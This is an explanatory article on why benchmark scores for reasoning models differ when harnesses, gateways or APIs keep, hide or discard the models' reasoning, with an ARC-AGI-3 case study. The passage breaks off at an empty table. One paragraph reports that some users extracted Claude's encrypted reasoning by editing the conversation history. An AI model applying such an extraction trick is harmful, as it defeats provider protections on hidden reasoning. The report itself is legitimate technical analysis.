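# Comparing AI benchmark scores across providers when the models' reasoning is hidden or discarded

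## Reasoning models, hidden reasoning and what a benchmark score measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, outside testers publish their own, and people who choose or regulate models compare the numbers. The comparison is difficult because a score also depends on the conditions of the test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one OpenAI model scores 62.7% on a set of puzzle games under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another that lets it reuse its earlier reasoning. Current models write out this reasoning before they answer, but their makers mostly hide it, and some test set-ups discard it partway through a task.

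A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Two papers in 2022 showed that the tokens a model generates before its answer can strongly affect whether the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave models eight example problems with the steps of each solution written out, then posed a new problem. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% and that of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, compared with giving the same models examples that contained only answers. On problems that take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. Models that printed a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, scored about the same as models that wrote no steps, which suggests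 that a model needs to write out real working before it answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised the GSM8K score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%.

A reasoning model writes out its working without being asked, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) taught o1 to break problems down, correct its own mistakes and switch approach, and its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time reasoning during the test itself. The tokens a model generates while reasoning are called reasoning tokens, and they can far outnumber the tokens in its answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning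 models using the Responses API* (2025), o4-mini uses 148 tokens to respond to a request for a joke. Of these, 128 are reasoning tokens, and the customer receives only the two-line joke.

### One task in two calls

The same OpenAI guide gives a simple example in which someone asks o4-mini what the weather is like in Paris today. The model cannot know this from its training, so it needs a tool, a short function that looks up the temperature at a pair of coordinates.

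The customer's program sends the question and a description of the tool to OpenAI's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another company's model. One request and its response make up a call. In the first call, o4-mini generates some reasoning and then a request to run the function for latitude 48.8566 and longitude 2.3522. The customer's program runs the function and gets back 16.3 degrees. It then makes a second call, which contains the original question, everything the model produced in the first call, and the temperature. The model then writes the answer.

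The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program that sends the model the task, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model receives next. Control over what the model receives matters most here, because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next by itself. To continue from earlier work, the harness must put the earlier material back in or instruct the provider's server to do so. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by taking actions, may need hundreds of calls for one benchmark problem, and the harness must determine what goes back in each time.

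### Less reasoning, discarded reasoning and hidden reasoning

People who discuss "missing" reasoning often run three situations together.

A tester can limit how much a model reasons within a call by using the provider's reasoning effort setting or a token cap. OpenAI's effort labels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", although each model accepts only some of them (GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none"). The token cap is cruder because it limits all the text a model generates in one call, including the reasoning. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to reasoning in its Claude models, describes effort as "soft guidance" and the cap as "a strict limit". If a model hits the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens but receives no visible answer, and a benchmark will normally mark that as a failure even if the model was close to the solution.

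Reasoning can also disappear between calls. In the Paris task, the harness could send back the question, the function request and the temperature but leave out the reasoning from the first call. OpenAI concedes that on a task this small the model will probably do well with or without that reasoning. But an agent repairing a large program might work out in its fortieth call why a test keeps failing. If the harness discards the reasoning, the agent has to work that out again in the forty-first call, unless it also wrote the conclusion somewhere the harness preserves.

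Hidden reasoning differs from discarded reasoning because the model still has it. Anthropic's API gives the customer at most a summary of the reasoning, and on recent models an empty field by default, but it attaches an encrypted copy of the full text. The harness sends this copy back unread, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. A separate model writes the summary, which never reaches the model that did the reasoning. Google staff explained the same thing in 2025, when developers on the company's forum blamed worse answers on the switch from full reasoning to summaries. The summary is "purely cosmetic" and the model "still reasons with full thoughts for all queries", according to a reply in the thread *Massive Regression* that TechIssuesToday attributes to Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead for Google's Gemini API.

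Reducing or discarding a model's reasoning changes what the model can do, while hiding it changes what other people can check. VentureBeat quotes one developer who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" without the raw text. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for an outside evaluation, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Someone who only reads the published score has even less access, and usually cannot tell from the answers alone whether the model had its earlier reasoning.

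The confusion arises because hidden reasoning is easy to discard by accident. A simple harness saves the text it receives and sends it back with each call. If the provider leaves the reasoning out of that text, later calls won't include the reasoning, even though nobody chose to discard it.

### Why providers hide it

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it was hiding the raw reasoning partly to keep the option of monitoring it for signs such as the model manipulating the user. It argued that monitoring works only if the company does not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users that untrained text directly. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Kilpatrick justified hiding the raw reasoning in the Gemini app by saying that very few users read it, but acknowledged in the same post that developers have good uses for it.

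Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop rivals from copying its abilities through distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. It also says that some had got around the encryption by editing the conversation before a block of reasoning, which could make Claude print that reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, the API therefore returns an error if the harness has altered anything that came before the reasoning. Customers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, and the model then answers without it. This measure to protect hidden reasoning therefore causes reasoning to be discarded in any harness that rewrites its own history and uses that option.

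Goedecke gives a less charitable account in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide*. The Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface, can store the conversation on OpenAI's servers, so the harness can send an identifier instead of resending the whole transcript. OpenAI promotes it as the way to get better performance at lower cost. Goedecke argues that storing conversations doesn't make a model more capable, and that a harness could carry the reasoning forward under the old interface if OpenAI let it have the text. On this view, the new interface works around a problem OpenAI created by keeping the reasoning secret.

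Goedecke seems right about the mechanism, since readable reasoning would need neither an identifier nor an encrypted copy. OpenAI also reports that in its tests the new interface doubled the use of caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process, from 40% to 80%. Goedecke maintains that caching works just as well with the old interface. No setting in Anthropic's API now returns Claude's raw reasoning, so Goedecke's contrast with Claude as a model that returns its reasoning word for word is out of date. Goedecke and OpenAI agree that OpenAI's models look weaker through an interface that loses their reasoning, and for anyone comparing scores this matters more than OpenAI's motive.

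### A score as a function of its settings

Benchmarks "rarely measure AI models in isolation", as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts it. For a given set of tasks, one can write the score as

$$S = f(m, e, c, r, h, t, k, g) + \varepsilon$$

where *m* is the exact model version, *e* the reasoning effort, *c* the token cap, *r* what the model retains between calls, *h* the harness with its prompts, *t* the tools, *k* the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them, and *g* the grading. The last term, *ε*, is chance. A published score typically comes with the model's name and a few of these.

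The number of attempts per problem can greatly affect a model's score. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000. All three figures are accurate, but a table with a single AIME column can show only one of them.

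Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, has traced several other factors that affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Grading can also affect scores considerably when a second language model does it. Sometimes the model doesn't get the setting a tester requested. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels through an intermediary, OpenRouter. With one host, the scores were the same at all three levels because the effort setting didn't reach the model correctly. Other hosts capped the model's output below the roughly 32,000 tokens it needs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

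These inputs interact, so one cannot correct a score by adding a fixed amount for each setting that differs. Retaining reasoning has no effect when a benchmark takes one call per question, but can be the largest influence on the score when it takes hundreds. A length cap that no answer reaches at low effort may cut off a large share of answers at high effort, so raising the effort can lower the score.

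Chance limits the precision of any benchmark score. At a true accuracy of 77%, the score from one pass over the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198}$, or about 3 percentage points. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on this benchmark, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it could not distinguish that spread from noise.

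There is no settled standard for which inputs a tester must fix or disclose. The US standards agency NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft includes comparability across models among its principles and warns that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance.

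Two scores can be treated as directly comparable if any differences in settings are too small to explain the gap between the scores, or are part of what the person comparing them wants to measure. Requiring identical settings would rule out nearly every comparison between providers, because their effort labels and interfaces don't match.

The size of the gap between two scores therefore matters as much as the settings. If two models tested with different harnesses score five points apart on SWE-bench Verified, the gap is weak evidence that one model is better, because changing the harness alone has produced larger differences. A forty-point gap on that benchmark would be hard to attribute to the harness. The same margin for harness effects does not apply to other benchmarks, as the puzzle-game scores of GPT-6 Astra show.

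Whether two published scores are comparable also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between two coding products, each with its maker's own harness, wants scores that include the harness, because it will be buying the harness too. The same scores can be useless to a researcher who wants to know which underlying model reasons better. Epoch AI recommends a standardised harness for that purpose.

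## Finding out whether a model's reasoning was kept, hidden or discarded

Even when a provider's interface preserves reasoning, the harness or other software in between can lose it. A tester therefore has to know the interface's rules and check what happened during the run.

Most of the rules depend on where a turn begins and ends. A turn starts with a message from the user and ends with the model's final answer, and it may contain many calls. The Paris weather task takes two calls but one turn, because the second call sends the model a tool result, not a new user message. If the user then asks about tomorrow's weather, a second turn starts. Several interfaces keep reasoning within a turn and delete it when the next one starts.

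### OpenAI's two interfaces

Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, has no official field for reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. In the Paris task, the harness gets back only the request to run the temperature function. The second call then contains the question, the model's function request and the figure of 16.3 degrees, but none of the reasoning behind the request. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't do the task this way, because OpenAI lets them call functions only through its newer interface, the Responses API. Testing them as agents over Chat Completions requires a harness in which the model writes its actions as ordinary text, and the reasoning still doesn't carry over from one call to the next.

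The Responses API returns a reasoning item along with the function request. For the second call, the harness can either send the identifier of the first response (`previous_response_id`), in which case OpenAI's server fills in everything that came before, or keep the history itself and send back every item it received, including the encrypted reasoning. Either way, the model receives its earlier reasoning along with the temperature. In May 2025, a harness that kept its own history received the encrypted reasoning only if it requested it. By December 2026, the API included it by default whenever OpenAI wasn't storing the responses. When OpenAI stores them, it keeps them for 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, so a harness can't resume an older run from its identifier alone.

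Whether a model can use its earlier reasoning after a new user message depends on the model's version. OpenAI's guide of May 2025 said that the API ignores reasoning from earlier turns even if the harness sends it back. Models older than GPT-5.6 still behave this way by default. OpenAI's *Model guidance* says that GPT-5.6 models instead receive all the earlier reasoning that is available, and that a setting called `reasoning.context` switches between `current_turn` and `all_turns`. The same harness will therefore lose reasoning between turns with GPT-5.5 and keep it with GPT-5.6. If the newer model scores higher on a benchmark with several user messages per task, some of the gain may come from this change of default.

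OpenAI's server also removes reasoning when a run switches to another model family, to a less capable model in the same family or to another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if the harness has edited anything before that reasoning, for example by shortening an old tool result. Deleting a whole item does not by itself cause a removal. The call still succeeds in all these cases. The response lists each removal and its reason in a field called `input_transformations`, which helps only if the harness logs that field.

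### Claude and Gemini

Claude's first response in the Paris task contains a thinking block, which holds the encrypted reasoning, followed by the function request. The harness must return both with the temperature, and Claude then continues from where it stopped. On older Claude models that reason within a fixed token budget, the API returns an error if the thinking block is missing. On models with adaptive thinking, where Claude decides when to reason, a turn need not begin with a thinking block, so the API may not return an error when one is lost. If the harness switches thinking on or off between the function request and the result, the API runs that call with thinking disabled and returns no error.

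Claude models can read the reasoning of only some other Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, and the API drops it without an error when a run moves from Fable to Opus. A run can lose reasoning even if the tester doesn't switch models. Anthropic notes that if Claude refuses a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model answers without the first model's reasoning. A computer security benchmark, where refusals are likely, could therefore lose reasoning on an unknown number of problems.

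On some models, Anthropic's check for edited history, which protects against distillation, also depends on the customer's account. Anthropic applies the check to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. If two testers run Opus 5.5 with the same history-rewriting harness, the one with an older account can therefore keep the reasoning while the one with a newer account gets an error, or loses the reasoning if they have chosen to have affected blocks removed.

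Google attaches its encrypted copy, a "thought signature", to the function request. In the Paris task, the harness has to send the request back with the signature in the same place. Google's *Thought signatures* gives a longer example, checking a flight and then booking a taxi, in which the third call to the model must include the signatures from both function requests. If one is missing, Gemini 3 returns an error that names the function call it belongs to. Google checks only the current turn, however, and omitting the signatures attached to plain text answers produces no error, although Google warns that it may degrade performance.

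On Gemini 2.5, a missing signature lowers the quality of responses but doesn't stop the run, according to *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures*, a blog post from Helix, which sells software for AI agents. Even on Gemini 3, a harness can pass the signature check by sending a fixed placeholder. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls this a last resort because it hurts the model's performance. A developer who adds the placeholder to clear an error may therefore get a complete run with a lower score.

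### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and read its reasoning in full. Before each call, a small program called a chat template converts the list of messages into the single text that the model receives, and determines which earlier reasoning that text includes. OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss-120b is to keep the reasoning while the model is still calling tools and drop it once the model has given a final answer. In the Paris task, the text should include the model's reasoning when the temperature arrives, but not when the user asks about tomorrow.

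The template can include only what the harness sends. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, returns the reasoning in a separate field called `reasoning_content`. If a harness copies the model's message without that field, the model has no access to its earlier reasoning, even though the tester could read it.

Discarding reasoning is not always a fault. Some open-weight models drop it at each user message by design, while others preserve it, and Fireworks AI advises running a model the way its developer trained it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were trained to give their best output in ordinary conversations without reasoning from earlier turns, with an exception for tool calls within a turn. Forcing every model to keep all its reasoning could put some of them in conditions that were not part of their training.

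The documented defaults, for a harness that sends everything back correctly, are as follows:

| Model | Second call of the same turn | After a new user message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 (Responses API) | Model sees its reasoning | API removes it |
| GPT-5.6 models (Responses API) | Model sees its reasoning | Model still sees it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Model sees its reasoning | Model still sees it |
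| Earlier Claude models | Model sees its reasoning | API removes it |
| Gemini 3 | Model sees its reasoning; error if the signature is missing | No check for missing signatures |
| gpt-oss-120b | Model sees its reasoning | Chat template should remove it |

### How gateways and frameworks lose reasoning

Testers who compare many models often use a gateway, which gives the harness one interface to many providers and translates each request. Most gateways copy the Chat Completions format, which has no place for Claude's thinking blocks. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, the documentation of a widely used gateway, describes how chat programs built for OpenAI's format ignore the thinking blocks in Claude's response and leave them out when they rebuild the conversation for the next call. Anthropic's API then rejects that call.

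LiteLLM recommends a setting called `modify_params`, which removes the request for thinking from a call when the thinking blocks are missing, so the call goes through. On models where thinking is off by default, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude then does that step without its earlier reasoning or any new reasoning. On Claude 5 models, thinking is on unless a request disables it, so Claude should still reason, but without its earlier work. The tester sees a normal response in both cases.

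A gateway can also have the opposite effect. If a request to GPT-5.4 or later includes both tools and an effort setting, LiteLLM sends it through the Responses API even though the harness used the Chat Completions format. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, LiteLLM does this by default only if the name the customer chose for the model begins with "gpt-5.4", so requests to a model named "my-reasoning-model" would stay on Chat Completions. Even if a report says a run used Chat Completions, the requests may therefore have gone through the Responses API.

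Some losses come from small mistakes in handling the data. When Gemini streams an answer in pieces, the signature may arrive in a piece with no text, and a program that skips pieces without text will discard it. Anthropic sometimes returns reasoning under the label `redacted_thinking`, and a filter that saves only blocks labelled `thinking` will lose it. In a forum thread, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reported that Google's agent kit appeared to strip the signatures when it saved a conversation to a database. The developer noticed the fault because Gemini 3 returned an error, but it could have gone unnoticed on Gemini 2.5.

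A harness can lose reasoning at every step if it sends tool results as user messages. Some harnesses do this instead of using the provider's function calling. They ask the model to write a command as text, then run it and send back the output as a user message. The API treats each output as the start of a new turn. With earlier Claude models, the API strips all previous thinking when it receives a user message that is not a marked tool result. OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 also drop reasoning at a new turn by default. An agent that takes 100 steps would lose its reasoning up to 99 times, even if the harness returned everything. With Gemini 3, this design also avoids the missing-signature error, because there are no function calls to check.

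Evaluation frameworks also have their own settings for handling reasoning. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has an option called `reasoning_history` that controls how much earlier reasoning goes back to the model. UK AISI's *Reasoning* lists the values "none", "all", "last" and "auto", with "auto" as the default, and suggests "last" to stop reasoning from filling the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Readers can't tell which setting was used just from knowing that a score came from Inspect.

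The same software also translates effort labels, and the translations differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has no effort levels and takes a token budget for its reasoning instead. When a tester requests "high" effort, Inspect sets that budget to 16,000 tokens and LiteLLM sets it to 4,096. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* gives the budget as 80% of the token cap, or 51,200 tokens if the cap is 64,000. Three testers could all truthfully report "Claude Sonnet 4.5, high effort" when the largest budget was more than twelve times the smallest.

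Providers and hosts sometimes accept a setting and then ignore it. Amazon's Bedrock service does this with OpenAI's "pro" mode, which applies more computation to each answer, so OpenRouter sends pro requests only to hosts that apply the setting. Amazon's and Google's clouds also accept an instruction to let Claude reason between tool calls, even when the chosen model can't do so. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* warns that "acceptance is not the same as effect". LiteLLM can also round an effort level to one that the host supports, such as from "medium" to "high". It records the change in a log line that its server hides by default.

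### One model, eleven hosts

An experiment in August 2025 gives an idea of how much such faults can affect scores. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times through each of eleven hosts, with effort set to "high". The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 90.0% at Parasail, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. The exam has 30 problems, so Azure's median was four problems lower than that of the leading hosts.

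Only Azure's score has a confirmed cause. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure was using an old version of vLLM, a program for running language models, that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at "medium". Microsoft fixed the problem the day before Willison's post. By August 20, Artificial Analysis had updated its results, and Azure's score had risen to 93.3%. The rise suggests that the ignored setting had lowered the score by about 13 points, although Microsoft may have changed other things at the same time.

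CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, which Willison thinks helps explain its score. It does not appear in the updated chart. Groq also rose to 93.3%, though Willison does not explain why it scored lower before. Parasail stayed at 90.0%, and Google's Vertex service was added at 83.3%.

Amazon's AIME score had fallen from 83.3% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem, with no explanation. In Epoch AI's later tests of this model, Amazon's Bedrock was the host that did not receive the effort setting correctly. A similar fault could explain the AIME score, but this is a guess because Epoch AI used a different benchmark and reached the model through a gateway.

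Each AIME problem takes a single call, so reasoning lost between calls can't explain any of the spread in scores. On an agent benchmark, a host with a faulty chat template could also lose reasoning between calls. OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test that hosts can run to check whether they handle tool calls for gpt-oss correctly. It helps a tester only if the host has run it recently or the tester runs it.

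### Checks on a run

Hidden reasoning is the easiest to identify. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, so a count of 2,000 with no reasoning text means the model reasoned and OpenAI hid the text. Claude returns a thinking block with an empty text field when its reasoning is hidden, and no thinking block if it didn't reason.

To find out whether reasoning was discarded, a tester should first log the full requests and responses. OpenAI's responses include the `reasoning.context` mode that applied, and both OpenAI and Anthropic list reasoning that they removed. These fields cover only reasoning that reached the server. A response can show `all_turns` even if the harness never sent any reasoning back, because the setting does not create missing reasoning items. The logged requests show whether the harness sent them. If an open-weight model runs on the tester's own machine,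 the tester can print the chat template's output and check whether it contains the reasoning.

**Token counts.** If a model receives its earlier reasoning, that reasoning takes up space in the next call's input. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the input tokens of the two calls, $O_1$ all the tokens the model generated in the first call, $R_1$ the reasoning tokens among them, and $T$ the length of the tool result. Then compute

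$$G = I_2 - I_1 - (O_1 - R_1) - T$$

This is the growth in input that the visible material doesn't explain. It should be close to $R_1$ if the model received its reasoning and close to zero if it didn't, give or take a few formatting tokens.

Suppose the first call has 400 input tokens and the model generates 2,060 tokens, of which 2,000 are reasoning and 60 are the function request. The tool result adds 20 tokens. If the reasoning was kept, the second call should have about 400 + 2,060 + 20 = 2,480 input tokens. If it was discarded, the count should be about 400 + 60 + 20 = 480. A count of 650 would suggest that the harness had sent back a summary of the reasoning as ordinary text.

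The check works well for Claude because Anthropic charges for earlier thinking as input only when Claude receives it. With GPT-5.6, a tester can first calibrate the check by continuing one stored response twice with the same new user message, once with `current_turn` and once with `all_turns`. The two input counts should differ by roughly the number of tokens in the earlier reasoning.

The test problem has to be hard, because the count is uninformative if the first call involved little reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude can answer a request without thinking at any effort level. GPT-5.6 may also use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt. The tester must include any input tokens that the provider reports separately as cached. Truncation or compaction between the two calls will shrink the input and hide the difference.

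**Repeated work.** An agent that has lost its reasoning may reopen the same files, repeat searches or work out the same plan at each step. *Why Your Model Searches the Same Files Twice*, by the coding-agent maker Roo Code, treats repeated file searches as a typical symptom. Roo Code had a product to promote, but Anthropic also warns that dropping thinking blocks can "significantly increase output tokens". A tester can count duplicate tool calls and compare the reasoning tokens per step with those from a second run that deliberately removes the reasoning. If the two runs look alike, the agent may have been losing its reasoning in the first run too.

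Looking for repeated work is the weakest of the checks, and is more useful for finding suspicious runs than for determining what happened in them. Agents have good reasons to read a file again, such as after editing it. A model that writes thorough notes in its visible messages may repeat very little even when its reasoning is gone, and newer Claude models can write short progress notes between tool calls.

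To test whether the model can recall a private choice, the tester can ask it to pick a four-digit number in its reasoning, call the weather tool without writing the number anywhere else, and then state the number along with the temperature. The whole instruction needs to be in the first message, because a later question from the user would start a new turn and test a different rule for keeping reasoning.

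A model without its reasoning may make up a number, and the tester can't read the hidden reasoning to check. To tell the difference, the tester can save the first response and repeat the second call from it ten times. The number should stay the same if the model still has its reasoning and vary if it doesn't. Because models tend to favour certain numbers, even made-up ones may match, so the tester should repeat the whole procedure from several fresh first calls. Numbers that stay the same within each set of ten but differ between sets are good evidence that the reasoning was kept.

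The test doesn't work if the model doesn't pick a number until it has to state one, or if it reveals the number in its visible text or the function request. Some Claude models may refuse requests that look like attempts to extract their reasoning, so the prompt should ask only for the number. A pass applies only to the point in the conversation that was tested. A model can recall its choice after a tool result but lose it at the next user message or after the harness compacts a long conversation, so each of these points needs its own test.

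## ARC-AGI-3: the same models with and without their earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games, and several models have scores on it both with and without their earlier reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, built its 135 games by hand and gives players no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, infer the rules from sparse feedback, recover from wrong assumptions and carry what it learned from one level to the next. A game can take hundreds of actions, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning after each action can make the model work out the same rules hundreds of times.

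At each step, the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that stand for 16 colours, along with the actions it may take. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that nothing in this input names the objects or states the goal. In the game cd82, for example, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must combine them to recreate a target pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth step but never combined them, and scored 0% on the game.

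Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. Official scores come from a semi-private set of 55 games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but a model's provider receives during a test. The public games seem easier for models. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so one model's public score isn't comparable with another's semi-private score.

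### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed. For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median action count among the players who completed each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than this baseline.

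Suppose a game has two levels, with a baseline of 20 actions for the first and 50 for the second. A model that completes the first level in 15 actions and the second in 50 scores 100%, and it can't score higher by taking 10 and then 30. A model that completes the first level in 40 actions but never completes the second gets partial credit for the first and none for the second.

The formula also gives harder levels more weight than introductory ones. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions, failed the second and received 2.04% for the game. Discarding a model's reasoning can therefore lower its score both by making it waste actions rediscovering rules and by keeping it from reaching the levels that count most.

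Most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so about half of those players took more actions than the baseline. Players who gave up on a level presumably got no credit for it.

### OpenAI's experiment with retained reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by its models' official scores on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, though it had already finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. When OpenAI examined Sol's attempts, it found that the official harness discarded all the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

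The harness also truncated the history by deleting the oldest messages once the total passed 175,000 characters. If each grid cell takes one character, a game frame takes 4,096 characters, so about 42 frames fit within the limit. By its hundredth action, the model would have lost more than half of the frames it had seen.

OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. At maximum effort, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

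The drop in output tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. If the new harness had just let Sol think for longer, output tokens should have risen. They fell because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move.

However, the experiment changed at least three things at once. OpenAI retained the reasoning, used compaction, and set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the change of limit minor because most of the text is grids, in which each character is about one token. But a token of ordinary English is closer to four characters, so the new limit left more room for notes and reasoning.

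OpenAI says that retaining the reasoning led to shorter thinking and more coherent strategies, and that compaction then raised the score further with fewer tokens. But it published only the combined result, which doesn't show how much each of these two main changes contributed to the 25-point gain. Retaining reasoning might also have helped less without compaction, because it makes the history longer and so could push old frames out sooner under truncation.

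OpenAI's result calls for some caution because the company tested its own model on games that anyone can study. But it used general product settings, not ones built for these games, and ARC Prize later measured an even larger gap with a newer OpenAI model on the semi-private set. ARC Prize responded in July that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

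Sol's new score of 38.3%, on the public set in OpenAI's harness, does not show that it was better than Claude Opus 5, the official leader at the time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.2% at high effort. In the official harness, Sol's public score was about 1.7 times its semi-private score. If the same ratio held in OpenAI's harness, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private set. The ratio may well differ, but the calculation shows that the choice of games alone could reverse the two models' order.

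### Was it the model or the harness?

Discarding a model's reasoning also affects what people conclude from its mistakes. Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble turning its observations into a single theory. In the game ar25, the model identified that objects moved as mirror images, but it kept revisiting what kind of game this was, considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

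ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model, and it may have been. But a model might also keep reopening a question it had already answered because it loses its reasoning after every action. The analysts could hardly tell which explanation was right, because GPT-5.5's reasoning was hidden from them. They had to rely on separate runs that encouraged the model to describe its thinking in visible text.

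Lost reasoning explains the failures of Opus 4.7 less well, because that model tended to form a wrong theory early and keep to it. In ka59, it misunderstood what a click did, completed the first level anyway, and then carried the mistake into the second. It may have done so because its notes preserved the conclusion without the doubts or evidence behind it, but a model with all its reasoning could make the same mistake.

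The instructions in the official harness also affect how much a model loses when its earlier reasoning is discarded. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a change in the default prompt that explicitly invites the model to write notes to carry forward along with its action. A model that doesn't write such notes will lose more. The scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 date from before this change, so part of the difference between them and later scores may come from the prompt.

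A harness can also give a model a memory that doesn't depend on hidden reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set with Schema. With OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction, the score had been 38.3%.

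That figure includes second attempts. Schema first ran Sol at "xhigh" effort, then reran at "max" any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the score. Even so, the reruns are unlikely to account for most of the 57-point gap. Much of the gap seems to arise because Sol lacked a reliable record of the game in the official harness and a way to test ideas against it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a related approach by Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. They gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

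### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between calls, though ARC Prize can't read it, and compacts long conversations.

Astra's notes were short and precise. In one game, it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record the coordinates of the control that rotates a mechanism, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to store a three-step plan. With the Standard harness, anything the model leaves out of its notes is lost, including ideas it has tried and rejected.

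The scores below are for the semi-private set, with the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
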